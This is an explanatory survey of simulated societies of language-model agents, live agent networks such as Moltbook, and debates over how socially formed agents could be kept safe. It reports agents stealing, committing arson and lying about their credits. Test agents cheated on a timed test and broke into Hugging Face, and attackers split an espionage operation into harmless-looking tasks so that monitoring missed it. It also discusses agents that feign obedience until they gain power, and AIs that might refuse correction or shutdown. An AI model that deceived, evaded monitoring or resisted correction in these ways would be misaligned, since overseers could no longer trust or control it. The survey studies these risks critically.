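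Evolutionary search has also returned, with language models doing the work of mutation. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) keeps a population of computer programs and repeats a simple cycle:

1. It selects some of the better programs found so far.
2. It shows them to a language model, which proposes changes.
3. It runs the changed programs and scores the results automatically.
4. It adds promising ones to the population.

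AlphaEvolve's results include a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where a method from 1969 needs 49. Ray had to invent a special language for Tierra because random changes almost always break ordinary code. A language model is trained on a great deal of code, so many of the changes it proposes at least make sense. Training on human text therefore reduces the computation that evolution needs.

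The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), which Clune helped develop, applies the idea to a program that writes software. The program edits its own code, and the system tests each new version and keeps an archive of many versions, not just the best. It raised its score on a set of real programming problems from 20% to 50% with the same underlying language model. It did worse when the researchers made it build only on its latest version. This recalls the result in Avida, where complex abilities sometimes evolved through less successful ancestors.

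Neither system is a society. The programs in AlphaEvolve do not meet, compete for food or copy one another, and people choose the tests that decide which ones survive. These systems provide good evidence that variation and selection work as a search method, but almost no evidence that social life produces intelligence.

Artificial life researchers have also borrowed from the rival approach. In 2024 the Tokyo company Sakana AI and its academic partners introduced ASAL, an automated search for new forms of artificial life. It searches the possible rules for worlds such as flocks of boids and cellular automata, and uses a model trained on captioned images to evaluate the results. Researchers can search for a world that matches a written description, one that keeps producing new patterns, or a collection of worlds that differ as much as possible. ASAL found flocking patterns and cell-like forms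 that its developers had not seen before.

This gives the field a measure it lacked in 1987, one that a computer can apply to millions of candidates without human judges. But the model learned what counts as similar or new from pictures and captions that people made. It also scores only how a world looks, so a world can score well even if its creatures can't do anything.

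## Simulated societies of language models

Agents in an artificial world can do far more when a language model makes their decisions. They can converse, plan a day and give reasons from the first step, because the model has already learned to do these things through large-scale training on human text. Since 2023, researchers have placed such models in worlds like those of earlier artificial-life research, with a map, neighbours and limited resources, and sometimes birth and death.

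### The town of Smallville

The best-known early example is Smallville, a town in the style of a video game that Joon Sung Park and colleagues at Stanford University and Google described in *Generative Agents* (2023). It had 25 inhabitants, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 produced everything they said and did. A language model keeps nothing from one request to the next, so the researchers wrote a program around it to give each inhabitant a continuous life:

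1. The program records what the inhabitant sees and does in a dated list, in plain English. This is its memory.
2. Before each decision, the program scores every memory for how recent, how important and how relevant it is, adds the three scores, and shows the model the memories with the highest totals.
3. Two or three times a day, the model reflects. It draws general conclusions from recent memories, such as that a neighbour is devoted to his research, and the program stores these as new memories.
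4. The model plans the day in broad outline, then divides the plan into steps of a few minutes.
5. The program turns the current step into movement or speech. If something unexpected happens, the model can change the plan.

Suppose a friend mentions a party. A memory of breakfast an hour ago might score 1.0 for recency, 0.1 for importance and 0.1 for relevance, a total of 1.2. A memory of yesterday's invitation might score 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9, a total of 2.3, so the model is given that memory and can reply sensibly.

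The researchers gave one inhabitant, a café owner, the intention to hold a Valentine's Day party. After two simulated days, 13 of the 25 inhabitants knew about it. The café owner had invited 12 of them, and five turned up at the right time. Nobody had programmed the news to spread, although the researchers had supplied the idea of the party and the model had learned what people do at parties from its training.

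Park and colleagues evaluated the system by interviewing its inhabitants and asking 100 people to rank the answers by believability. The full system did better than versions with less memory, reflection or planning, and better than crowd workers who wrote answers in character. This test was far more careful than the applause at Los Alamos, but it still measured observers' impressions.

### What the 85% figure means

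*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), a later study by Park and other colleagues, compared agents with real individuals. An AI interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. The researchers gave a language model each transcript and asked it to answer a large social survey as that person would.

The agents gave the same answer as their human counterparts about 69% of the time. When the participants took the survey again two weeks later, they repeated about 81% of their own answers. People often summarise the result as 85% accuracy, which is 69 divided by 81. It means that an agent predicted a person's answers 85% as well as the person's own earlier answers did. Agents given only basic demographic facts scored 0.71 on this measure, so the interview helped, but much of the score did not depend on it. In economic games, where participants decided how to share or invest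 money, the interview-based agents scored 0.66.

The study is good evidence that a model can approximate what an individual will say in a survey, but its 1,052 agents never interacted with one another. A group of such agents could still behave quite unlike a group of people, because small errors in how each agent reacts to others could build up, as small biases did in the naming game.

### Emergence World: five societies under the same rules

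Smallville ran for two simulated days, and its agents could not starve. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a harsher town that ran for 15 days of real time. It had more than 40 locations, live news and weather from New York, and over 120 actions for agents to choose from. Agents constantly lost energy and died if they ran out. To recharge, they needed credits, which they could earn by winning their neighbours' votes for their achievements, receive as gifts, or steal. They could also propose laws at the town hall, including laws to remove an agent from the world, and a proposal passed with 70% support.

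Researchers at the company Emergence AI ran five versions of a simulated world, each with ten agents and the same roles, rules and starting conditions. Four of the worlds each used a different model for all ten agents, and the fifth used a mix of the four models.

| World | Alive after 15 days | Crimes recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (all dead in about 4 days) | 183 |
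| GPT-5-mini | 0 (all dead within 7 days) | 2 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 |

The crime figures come from Emergence AI's own report, *Emergence World*, and count punches, thefts and arson. Crime rates do not account for which societies survived. The Grok and Gemini worlds both had about 45 crimes a day, yet one died out and the other lost nobody. The GPT-5-mini agents were almost entirely peaceful, but they did not do what they needed to survive, and they never cast a vote.

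The Claude world was in many ways the successful one. Its agents added 32 articles to the town's constitution, but 98% of their 332 votes were in favour, which the company compares to a rubber stamp. Akkil and colleagues also checked what agents said about their finances against payment records. They confirmed 18 cases in which Claude agents begged for credits by falsely claiming to have none, more than in any other world. That number overstates the difference, because one lie told to five neighbours counted as five cases and the Grok agents had only four days in which to lie. A count of crimes alone would have missed this dishonesty.

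### What happened in the mixed world

The mixed world had three Gemini agents, three Grok agents, two Claude agents and two GPT-5-mini agents. For each model, Akkil and colleagues compared the percentage of all actions that broke the rules in this world with the percentage in a world where every agent used that model.

| Model | In its own world (%) | In the mixed world (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 5.3 | 4.2 |
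| Grok | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Claude | 0 | 0.04 |

Emergence AI emphasises the last row and concludes that a safe agent can pick up unsafe norms from its neighbours. The evidence is three actions by one Claude agent, Kade, out of more than 8,000 by the two Claude agents. Kade threatened a Gemini agent, Flora, once and stole from it twice, after Flora had burned down Kade's home twice and the library twice. This looks more like retaliation than the gradual adoption of a norm, although it shows that a model with a clean record among peaceful agents may behave differently when attacked.

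The fall in Grok's rate is much larger. Akkil and colleagues attribute it to the restraint of the agents around it, but the roles had also changed. In the Grok world, two of the agents involved in the first day's fighting were the "conflict mediator", whose instructions recommended physical confrontation, and the "resource strategist", who was to build loyalty or destabilise rivals. Gemini played both roles in the mixed world. The researchers argue that the model matters more than the role, because the "risk researcher" broke the rules in 3.6% of its actions when Grok played it and 0.07% when Claude did. That is a fair reason to think models differ, but it does not show why Grok changed. Showing that would require comparing the same three roles in both worlds.

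Crime in the mixed world also stopped rising partway through. The paper suggests the agents may have developed some restraint. A simpler possible explanation, from the company's report, is that seven of the ten agents had died.

### How much weight the figures can bear

Emergence AI ran each version several times but does not say how many, and every figure above comes from a single run. The company says the overall character of each world was the same across runs, while the numbers varied. Some of the published numbers are also inconsistent. The paper's breakdown by agent lists 237 violations in the mixed world, not 352, and the paper attributes 28 arsons to Flora in one passage and 56 in another.

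Akkil and colleagues say they did not design the study to rank the companies' products, although Euronews (2026) reported the outcomes model by model. The study used cheaper versions of each company's models, and developers have since released much stronger ones. A newsletter commentary by aigovernancelead, also titled *Emergence World*, called the experiment a genuine advance in long-running tests but pointed to its small scale, its engineered tools and incentives, and the lack of an independent audit at the time.

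Every agent had a need for "influence", and its instructions listed punching and intimidating others among the ways to satisfy it, while adding that violence was a crime. The arson tool's description told agents to use it only if their character was "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". A model trained on fiction could easily take this as an invitation to play a villain. The differences between models are still informative, since all of them received the same instructions and Claude did not take on that role. But the experiment measured how models respond to instructions full of temptations to do harm, and it would take runs with other instructions to show how they behave in general.

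### TerraLingua: death, children and writing

None of the societies in Emergence World added a new member, so they could not show whether a culture builds up over generations. *TerraLingua* was designed to test this. It starts with 20 agents, all run by a fairly small open model, on a 50-by-50 grid. Each agent loses energy at every step, gains it by eating, and dies after 100 steps at most. An agent with enough energy can produce a child, which inherits a slightly altered list of personality traits. Agents see only their surroundings, nearby messages and a short note they wrote to themselves in the previous step.

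They can also leave written texts on the ground, which the researchers call artifacts. An agent that comes across one can read, change, carry off or destroy it, and the text can outlast its author. The researchers tried eight versions of the world, with five runs of each and a limit of 3,000 steps. Six of them show the main pattern:

| Version | Average duration (steps) | Texts per agent |
|---|---|---|
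| Standard, with scarce food | 1,671 | 5.3 |
| Instructions encourage creativity | 108 | 9.6 |
| Instructions give only the physical rules | 1,590 | 2.3 |
| Agents see the last 20 steps | 755 | 2.8 |
| Plentiful food, and agents see the last 20 steps | 419 | 3.7 |
| Agents cannot read the texts | 2,251 | 3.3 |

In the standard worlds, later texts built on earlier ones. In one run, notes about first meetings led to proposals for joint projects, then to rules for sharing energy, and finally to a master plan that drew on other agents' maps of food. The longest chain of such texts averaged 175 links, compared with 102 in the worlds with plentiful food. Agents also wrote guides, shared directories, orders to report to a command post and manifestos against such orders. One agent left a false warning that food was scarce in the south, and wrote in its reasoning that it hoped to keep others away.

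It is much less clear that anything improved. The populations that could not read one another's texts survived longest, and the researchers suggest this may be because they had less to process. Human culture spread largely because it helped people to live, but culture in these simulations seems to have been a burden. The most complex texts came from the worlds that encouraged creativity. Those worlds lasted barely longer than one lifetime, so the texts' complexity must have come mainly from the model and its instructions. In the standard worlds, only about 0.4% of texts received a medium or high score for novelty.

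The texts could not act on the world either. One agent wrote an "Energy Sharing Hub" with directions to activate it and transfer ten units of energy, but activating it did nothing. *TerraLingua* treats the long chains of texts as cumulative culture, and they meet part of the definition because later agents kept and extended earlier work. For innovation to compound, each new text would also have to let agents do something they could not do before.

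### Plausible talk as evidence

The written record of a society of language models reads like history, which makes it easy to overinterpret. The models were trained on many constitutions and manifestos. When one of them writes a manifesto, it may be responding to political conflict among the agents, or it may be continuing a familiar kind of story. *TerraLingua* used other language models to label behaviour and trace the ancestry of texts, but those models were trained on the same kinds of stories and may also overinterpret the record. One of them compared the agents' notes to academic publishing.

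Project Sid, which the company Altera ran in the video game Minecraft in 2024, illustrates the difficulty. The researchers introduced an existing parody religion by making some of the agents its priests, and it then spread among the agents, so only the spread was a result of the simulation.

Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg reviewed this kind of research in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025) and found that many studies judged their simulations only by whether the behaviour seemed believable. Believable conversation can even be a sign that a simulation has left something out. In *Is this the real life? Is this just fantasy?* (2024), Xuhui Zhou and colleagues compared conversations in which a single model wrote both sides and knew both characters' secrets with conversations in which each character had its own model and private information, as people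 do. The single model produced more natural conversations and more successful outcomes because it avoided the hard part of social life, not knowing what the other person knows.

Checking what agents say against what they do helps researchers avoid overestimating misconduct. An automated classifier flagged 28 statements in the mixed world of Emergence World as deceptive, but Akkil and colleagues could confirm only 12. Some of the others were accurate complaints about thefts. The Grok agents made about 25 offers to buy votes, but the researchers found only two completed deals across all five worlds, and no completed bribes.

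Results can also depend on a few lines of instructions. In *TerraLingua*, instructions that encouraged creativity cut the average life of a population from 1,671 steps to 108. Agent-based modellers had the same problem with hand-written rules, but they could read every rule. A language model also has billions of learned connections that nobody can inspect in the same way, so a researcher has to vary the wording and the model to find out which results still hold.

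### Placing a mind in a society and forming one there

In all of these worlds, the models' weights, the adjustable numbers that hold what they have learned, never changed. Agents gained memories, and their surroundings filled with texts. In *TerraLingua*, selection could also favour some personality traits over others, but these traits were numbers in the agent's instructions, and every child ran on the same model as its parent. These societies could therefore select and recombine behaviours the model had already learned, but they did not create its underlying intelligence.

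If the researchers had erased Kade's memory after the feud with Flora, Kade would have been the same Claude Sonnet 4.6 that had lived peacefully in the other world. The hide-and-seek agents' weights, however, changed as they played, so erasing a record of past games would not have made them worse at building forts.

The distinction is not absolute. Memories are part of what makes a person who they are, and a model with a long enough record of its past may act very differently from one without it. A new society also changes an adult who emigrates. But that adult, like these models, already has a language and a sense of right and wrong when they arrive, so their experience there would be poor evidence about how a child acquires either.

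To test whether an agent raised in its own society would understand the world differently, researchers would have to let the agents' shared experience change their weights, as it did in Liu and colleagues' self-play training. They would also have to start without human text, and the agents would lose most of their abilities as a result.

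## Observations of AI agents on live networks

Language-model agents also meet on public websites, where no researcher controls what they read or whom they encounter. The largest such site is Moltbook, a discussion forum for AI agents that the technology executive Matt Schlicht opened in late January 2026. Agents post, comment and vote in topic-based communities, as people do on Reddit, and humans may only watch. Hindustan Times' *AI agents, Moltys, on Moltbook are reacting to humans* reported that more than 152,000 agents had joined within days. One agent complained that humans were taking screenshots of their conversations, and others proposed a private language and a religion called Crustafarianism.

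### Who is posting

The agents run on OpenClaw, a free program that a person installs on a computer and connects to a language model. The owner writes files that set the agent's personality, beliefs and posting rules, an arrangement that *When Agents Talk* (2026) calls delegated agency. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, describe how such an agent comes to post:

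1. The agent installs a file of instructions from Moltbook and registers, and its owner confirms this by email and with a post on X.
2. The agent adds Moltbook to its "heartbeat", a list of tasks that OpenClaw runs at regular intervals.
3. At each heartbeat, the agent downloads a checklist from Moltbook and works through it. It reads the latest posts, perhaps comments on one, and perhaps writes one.

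An agent gets no reward for any of this. It posts because the checklist tells it to.

Owners can also order a particular post at any moment. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to detect such orders from the timing of posts, since an agent that follows its heartbeat should post at fairly even intervals. Li divided the standard deviation of each agent's intervals by their mean. An agent that posts every four hours scores 0, while one with intervals of 1, 1 and 10 hours has a mean of 4 hours and a standard deviation of about 4.2 hours, so it scores just over 1. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Li counted as autonomous, and 54.8% scored above 1, which Li counted as human-influenced. Li also traced six of the phenomena that had made Moltbook famous, including the religion and the manifestos against humanity, and found that none of them started with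 a clearly autonomous agent.

The percentages are less reliable than they look. On 5 February, during Li's two weeks of data, Moltbook shortened the heartbeat from about four hours to 30 minutes. An agent that posted at every heartbeat, for eight days on the old schedule and five on the new one, would score about 1.2 without human interference. Automated accounts can be irregular for other reasons too. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 99 of the 100 busiest accounts acted in uneven bursts, often less than a second apart, far too fast for a person.

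It is also unclear how many people control the agents. Li recounts that the security company Wiz found about 17,000 people behind 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that nearly all of 106,916 linked X accounts controlled exactly one agent, and concluded that there were no bot farms. But 71% of those X accounts had neither a picture nor a description, and one person can open many accounts. In Li's data, four Moltbook accounts had written 32% of all comments.

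### Five studies and their measures

Researchers soon asked whether the agents were forming a society. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) looked for the back-and-forth that people ordinarily call social. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) examined whether agents change through contact with others. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested for several human social mechanisms, and *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) compared site-wide statistics with those of human platforms.

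| Study | Data | What it measured | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | First 3.5 days; 6,159 agents | Sustained exchange between agents | Very little |
| Li and colleagues | To 8 February; 38,830 agents that posted | Change in what agents write after votes or contact | None beyond chance |
| Feng and colleagues | One month; 148,335 agents | Response to upvotes, shared norms, emotion | Response to rewards, complaints about violations |
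| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 40 days; 120,811 agents that posted | Conversation, useful votes, focused communities | Little of any |
| De Marzo and colleagues | Eight months; 184,909 agents | Statistical patterns known from human forums | Many present, with some differences |

Much of the disagreement comes from the third column. A forum can have the same distribution of comments as Reddit even if its members never hold a conversation.

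### Little conversation

Conversations are rare on Moltbook. In Holtz's data, 93.5% of comments received no reply, and 34.1% of messages were exact copies of others. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that a post's first comment typically arrived within a minute, but that 91.4% of authors never commented in their own threads. According to a program that classifies arguments, 64.6% of comments had no argumentative connection to the messages they answered. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) describes the site as closer to a broadcast forum than a social network.

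Agents seldom replied to those that had replied to them. Holtz found that when one agent had replied to another, there was about a 20% chance that the other had ever replied back. Over longer periods, Feng and colleagues found a rate of 2.9% and Zerhoudi and colleagues 3.3%, compared with 22% to 60% on human platforms. The drop may be partly due to growth in the number of agents, because two agents are less likely to meet again among 100,000 others than among 6,000.

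The discussions were somewhat deeper than the data show, since Zerhoudi and colleagues could not collect every nested reply. De Marzo and colleagues had fuller records for discussions of 25 to 99 comments, and found that only 13.2% of these had no replies to comments. The longest chain was still typically three comments long, however large the discussion.

### Do agents change one another?

Li and colleagues define AI socialization as a change in an agent's observable behaviour caused by sustained interaction in a society of AIs. The definition excludes changes that would have happened anyway or that come from outside events. It is close to what the social theory of intelligence requires, because it concerns how a society changes its members.

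To test whether agents adapted to votes, the researchers converted each post into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then used these lists to calculate the distance between posts. They took ten consecutive posts by one agent, picked the three with the most votes and the three with the fewest, and checked whether the agent's next ten posts moved towards the popular ones and away from the unpopular ones. Suppose the first ten posts are on average 0.20 from the popular posts and 0.20 from the unpopular ones, and the next ten are 0.15 and 0.26 away. The agent has moved 0.05 closer to the popular posts and 0.06 further from the unpopular ones, a total of 0.11. Across all agents, the total centred on zero, and it looked almost the same when the researchers shuffled the votes at random.

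Commenting on a post had no measurable effect on agents' later posts either. Their next 20 posts were no more similar to the post they had commented on than to a random post from the same day. The researchers also published 45 posts asking agents to name influential members or notable posts. Only 15 got any comments, and only one got valid recommendations, which disagreed with one another.

The shuffled votes make this a careful test, but it covers only unusually active agents. An agent needed at least 20 posts to enter the first test and 40 to enter the second, while the average in Feng and colleagues' data was seven. Many of the busiest accounts were probably simple scripts, which would not adapt.

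Feng and colleagues report that agents respond strongly to rewards. They identified each agent's most upvoted post and calculated what share of its posts came afterwards. The share averaged about 60% for agents with the highest reputation scores and about 35% for those in the middle of the ranking. The researchers interpret a share above 50% as a sign that the reward increased posting. But an agent that posts once a day for ten days and publishes its most upvoted post on day four will score 60% without changing its pace. The researchers did not compare their results with shuffled data, so the results are weak evidence that upvotes caused agents to post more.

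They also found that agents' posts matched their stated personalities less closely after their greatest success, with average similarity falling from 0.345 to 0.256. This could be a response to reward, but the match was weakening over time anyway. Automated posts for creating a digital token also swamped the site in February and made up 57% of all posts in the data. An agent that joined in would have seemed to abandon its personality.

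### Norms and instructions

The same flood of token posts provides the best evidence for norms. When it spread into communities devoted to other subjects, agents objected. Of 886 posts that discussed the flood, 305 were complaints, some of them in communities it had not reached. So agents can recognise behaviour that is out of place and object to it publicly. Feng and colleagues call this enforcement, but they did not measure whether the complaints had any effect, and the agents may have been imitating the many human complaints about spam in their training data.

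Moltbook's own instructions had clearer effects. Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies of the instruction files to find six changes and compared agents' behaviour before and after each. When Moltbook limited what new agents could do in their first 24 hours, their average number of actions in that period fell from 33 to 4. Agents mostly ignored advice such as "upvote good posts" until it became a step in the checklist.

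These comparisons are the closest the Moltbook studies come to showing causes, but the site was changing quickly for other reasons. After Moltbook banned cryptocurrency promotion in its main community, the daily number of such posts there fell by 83%, but their share of the community's posts fell only from 40.5% to 35.7% because other posts also declined.

### Why the statistics look human

De Marzo and colleagues found that on Moltbook, as on Reddit, a few posts attract an enormous number of comments while most attract hardly any. A ten-hour-old post receives new comments at roughly a tenth of the rate of a one-hour-old post, much as on Twitter. Upvotes rise more slowly with comments on Moltbook than on Reddit, where a discussion with ten times as many comments has about ten times as many upvotes. On Moltbook, upvotes grow as the number of comments to the power 0.79, so ten times as many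 comments go with only about six times as many upvotes.

De Marzo and colleagues conclude that groups of AI agents have structural similarities to human societies. Most of these similarities lasted for eight months, although the number of agents active each week fell from a peak of about 124,000 to less than a tenth of that. But Holtz points out that such patterns also arise in many networks that are not social in any meaningful sense.

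The site's design could produce some of these patterns. Its feed can rank posts by score, so posts that are already popular get seen more. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, 63% of all posts were in the "general" community, the only one named in the instructions' code examples. Training is another possible source, since the models learned from human text that includes online discussions, and it may also explain the agents' tone. Feng and colleagues found more joy and trust and less anger than on Reddit, and *The Moltbook Files* attributes the agents' positive style to alignment training.

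### Agents that copied one another on a wiki

A second live case shows that it takes little to produce human-looking patterns. In May and June 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing found that they could edit a few small German wikis. Each agent had to answer a series of timed questions about public statistics. Agents that were further along left questions and answers on the wikis for others taking the same test, although nobody had asked them to cooperate.

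De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia used the complete record of edits to a wiki to work out what each agent could have seen before it wrote (*Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, 2026). They also simulated agents that start a new page 26% of the time and otherwise pick one of the last 100 edits at random and edit the same page. In the simulation, 8.4% of pages attracted at least ten different usernames, compared with 9.7% on the real wiki. The simulated agents had no preference for useful or popular pages. Some pages attracted many of them only because each new edit put the page back on the list of recent edits.

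Agents also copied one another's wording. If two forms compete, such as "R4" and "#4" for the fourth question, the chance that an agent writes the first is about

*a* + (1 − *a* − *b*)*s*

where *s* is the first form's share of the uses already on the page, and *a* and *b* are the chances of writing each form out of habit. If 80% of the uses on a page are "R4", and the habits are 5% and 4%, the chance is 0.05 + 0.91 × 0.8, or about 78%. Habits were stronger for things the model already did its own way, such as capitalisation. The logs do not record what agents actually read, so copying is an inference, but it is a convincing one for terms invented on the wiki.

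This is compatible with the finding that Moltbook agents do not influence one another, because an agent can follow the text in front of it without any lasting change. The wiki study measured what agents wrote with other agents' words in front of them, while the Moltbook study measured whether agents' later posts had changed. The wiki agents typically ran for an hour or two and remembered nothing from one run to the next. As in the simulated towns, the models' weights stayed the same, so neither site could show how growing up in a society would affect a mind.

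Copying helped newcomers on the wiki find and understand the answers. De Marzo and colleagues warn that it also makes a population of agents easy to steer. Whoever writes first can set a convention for everyone who arrives later, even without access to the models.

### When the group is less safe than its members

In a more serious incident in July 2026, agents from the same OpenAI testing system broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson's August review for the Cooperative AI Foundation, covers this case and two others. In one, instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinated through public code repositories during a security test. In the other, a hacking group used Claude agents for espionage.

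Anderson's main claim is that safety often does not carry over from individuals to groups. A group may be harder to monitor or correct than any of its members, and may be able to do dangerous things that none of them could do alone. In the espionage case, the clearest example, the hackers had Claude split the operation into harmless-looking tasks and gave them to separate agents. An agent that would have refused the whole operation could carry out its part, and monitoring did not catch the combination.

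The Hugging Face case is harder to interpret because it is unclear how much of the misconduct came from the group. The agents shared methods on a hidden message board, and some reasoned that they should continue because their peers were doing the same. Anderson thinks the group probably made their behaviour worse. But he notes that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat, so the board may have attracted badly behaved agents more than it created them. OpenAI had also turned off its monitoring for these tests and used models less likely to refuse hacking tasks. The records show that agents coordinated an attack, but isolating the group's effect would require a controlled comparison with agents working alone.

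## Arguments about the safety of socially formed agents

The agents in these incidents had learned most of what they knew from human text before they met one another. Agents that developed socially from the start might get both their skills and their motives from social life. The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo has argued that this could make them unusually dangerous, while the company Softmax considers raising agents socially the best hope of making powerful AI safe. Nobody has raised a highly capable agent this way, so both sides rely mostly on analogies with evolution and human society.

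### How social training could produce dangerous motives

Ngo set out the danger in *Multi-agent safety* (2020) and returned to it in *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety* (2021). AGI is short for artificial general intelligence, which was also the goal of Clune's proposal. Ngo considered training many agents in a rich shared world a plausible way to build it. His case that the result could be dangerous has four premises:

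1. The most important skills that agents learn in such a world are not the ones the reward names.
2. Competition among agents favours deception, manipulation and the gathering of resources.
3. Motives that agents acquire during long training survive a short period of tuning for real work.
4. Designers cannot easily correct those motives earlier, because it is unclear what good behaviour would be in an artificial world.

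If designers reward agents for gathering virtual food, the agents might try to get more than their rivals by working out the physics of their world, inventing a way to communicate or forming coalitions. The designers would care far more about these skills than about the food, but they would not have rewarded the skills directly. OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents learned to use ramps in this way, so the first premise has good support.

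Designers also have only loose control over what socially formed agents come to want. Ngo cites Ecoffet and colleagues (2020), who argue that incentives in open-ended environments depend on the reward in complex ways that are hard to predict. Clune, one of Ecoffet's co-authors, had already raised safety and ethical concerns about his own proposal for AI-generating algorithms. An algorithm that designs the agents, how they learn and their worlds leaves people with little control over the result.

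In support of the second premise, Ngo suggests that people may have become deceptive and hungry for power largely because they competed with one another. An AI trained only to answer questions would have less use for such traits. The Lausanne robots that came to hide food show that competition can encourage deception even in very simple agents.

The third premise rests on a comparison with human evolution. Natural selection gave humans basic drives over a very long time, and the few years of learning that prepare someone for a modern job do not remove them. Ngo imagines an agent that learned to amass resources because this helped in almost every situation it met. Its developers then tune it to run a company, where they do not want it to hoard anything for itself. The agent might drop the old motive, or it might keep the motive and realise that it will gain more by acting obediently until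 it has more power. It would look like a good chief executive in both cases, but Ngo thinks the second is more likely because it takes only one further inference, whereas the first means removing a goal that training reinforced for a very long time.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already argued that agents with almost any goal have reason to acquire resources as a means of achieving it. Ngo claims that training could make acquiring resources a goal in its own right.

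This is the least tested part of the argument, and counting inferences is a rough way to predict what a neural network will learn. Fairly brief tuning turns a language model from a text predictor into a helpful assistant, but this may not be a counterexample. The model does not gather resources or outwit rivals to predict text, so tuning may have had no such motive to remove. Ngo thought GPT-3 came closer than other AI of the time to his picture of long training followed by brief tuning, but he doubted that it was useful to describe GPT-3 as having motivations.

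The fourth premise makes it difficult to solve this problem by penalising bad behaviour during the long phase of training, before the motives become fixed. An office assistant that steals is plainly misbehaving, but an agent that raids a rival's store in a survival game may be playing as the designers intended. Researchers have proposed ways for people to judge the work of systems more capable than they are, but these methods are usually designed for tasks that people want done well. In a simulated world, the tasks matter only because they make the agents more intelligent.

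### Training agents to obey

Ngo proposed rewarding a motive, obedience, instead of particular behaviour. People, or characters representing them, would enter the simulated world and give instructions, and agents would receive large rewards for obeying and large penalties for disobeying. The instructions should often go against what the agents already want, so that only obedience is reliably rewarded. For example, an agent that has just gathered food might be told to give it away. Some instructions could even be ones nobody would want carried out in the real world, since the aim is for agents to put instructions ahead of every other motive.

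Ngo also wanted the orders to come very directly from humans, because a person giving an order is much more concrete than a goal like spreading one's genes. He suggests that evolution did not give people a desire to spread their genes as such because the idea was too abstract for our motivational system to pick up easily.

Readers of the proposal raised several objections. If a program checks whether agents obey an order to jump by measuring how long they are off the ground, the agents may learn to leap from cliffs or climb trees. If agents obey a voice from the sky, a rival can imitate it by climbing a tree and shouting "bring food". Training would then favour agents that distrust any order that isn't in the exact format they are used to, and they might therefore distrust most orders from real people. An agent might also obey only because it would otherwise die in the simulation, and stop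 obeying once it was outside the simulation.

Another reader used Ngo's own example to argue that an agent that first learns to preserve itself and gather resources may then learn to obey people as a good way to do both. Ngo agreed that this was a concern but hoped that introducing instructions early would help. Tuning an agent to run a company might begin when 99% of its training is over, but it could start receiving instructions after perhaps 20%. Starting early would help if motives gradually become harder to change, but an agent that only pretends to be obedient earns the same reward at any stage.

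Ngo used "obedience" to mean following the spirit of an instruction, which requires an agent to work out what the speaker wants. He still preferred the word to "doing what a human wants", because an AI with that aim might act before anyone asked it to.

### Softmax's case against control

Softmax rejects obedience as the goal of AI alignment. It is led by Emmett Shear, who co-founded the video site Twitch and was briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive. Softmax's *Align to flourish* uses the term "hierarchical alignment" for the usual approach, in which an AI follows somebody's rules or intentions. This approach fails when the rules or the person in charge are wrong, and the smarter the AI, the more often it will know better than the people directing it. Control would therefore become less effective as AI systems became more powerful.

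Softmax's alternative is organic alignment, in which individuals that depend on one another come to share the goal of their group's flourishing. A liver cell and a muscle cell do different work, but both serve the body. Members of families and teams also take on different roles for the good of the group, and have to keep adjusting as the membership changes. Softmax thinks intelligence would strengthen this kind of alignment, because smarter agents should be better at working out what the group needs and what part they should play in it.

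In The Cognitive Revolution's *Controlling Tools or Aligning Creatures?* (2025), Shear argues that a sufficiently powerful AI would be dangerous even if it were perfectly controlled, because it would give enormous power to people with ordinary judgment. The people who carry out a mad king's orders eventually stop obeying him, but a tool would keep carrying them out. Shear argues that an AI that cared about people could refuse a terrible order, as a decent person would. Shear still wants developers to keep building controllable tools, as long as these remain less intelligent than humans.

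Windows on Theory's *Machines of Faithful Obedience* (2025) instead addresses the problem of bad orders by proposing AIs that are faithful and obedient to responsible actors, together with work to give defenders the advantage over attackers. Other people with well-defended systems would then be the safeguard against a malicious user, so the AI would not have to overrule anyone. The essay accepts that the transition to powerful AI would still be risky.

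Shear is right that an obedient AI is only as safe as its orders. But an AI that can refuse bad orders can also refuse good ones, such as an order to shut down, if its judgment is wrong. One commenter on *alignment first intelligence later*, a post about Softmax, wanted AIs that accept correction and follow a precise specification, and did not see how training in simulated worlds could produce them. A reply presenting Softmax's view agreed that such training could not, and said this was intentional because any fixed description of goodness will fail in sufficiently unfamiliar situations. That may be true, but Softmax's approach gives up a safeguard that people can inspect, and nobody has yet shown that its replacement works.

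### Cancers and coups

In Complex Systems' *AI alignment, with Emmett Shear* (2025), the host, Patrick McKenzie, objects that a cancer cell spreads at the expense of the body it belongs to. Shear accepts the comparison and says that a failure of organic alignment looks like cancer, while a failure of hierarchical alignment, which relies on control, looks like a coup.

When every member of a group has to keep aligning itself with the group, any of them can go wrong, as a cell does in cancer. The failure starts small, whereas a coup can transfer everything a ruler controlled at once. But if one in 100,000 agents goes wrong in a population of a million, ten will fail. Shear therefore thinks the group needs something like an immune system, and imagines an AI police force that tracks down agents that turn criminal.

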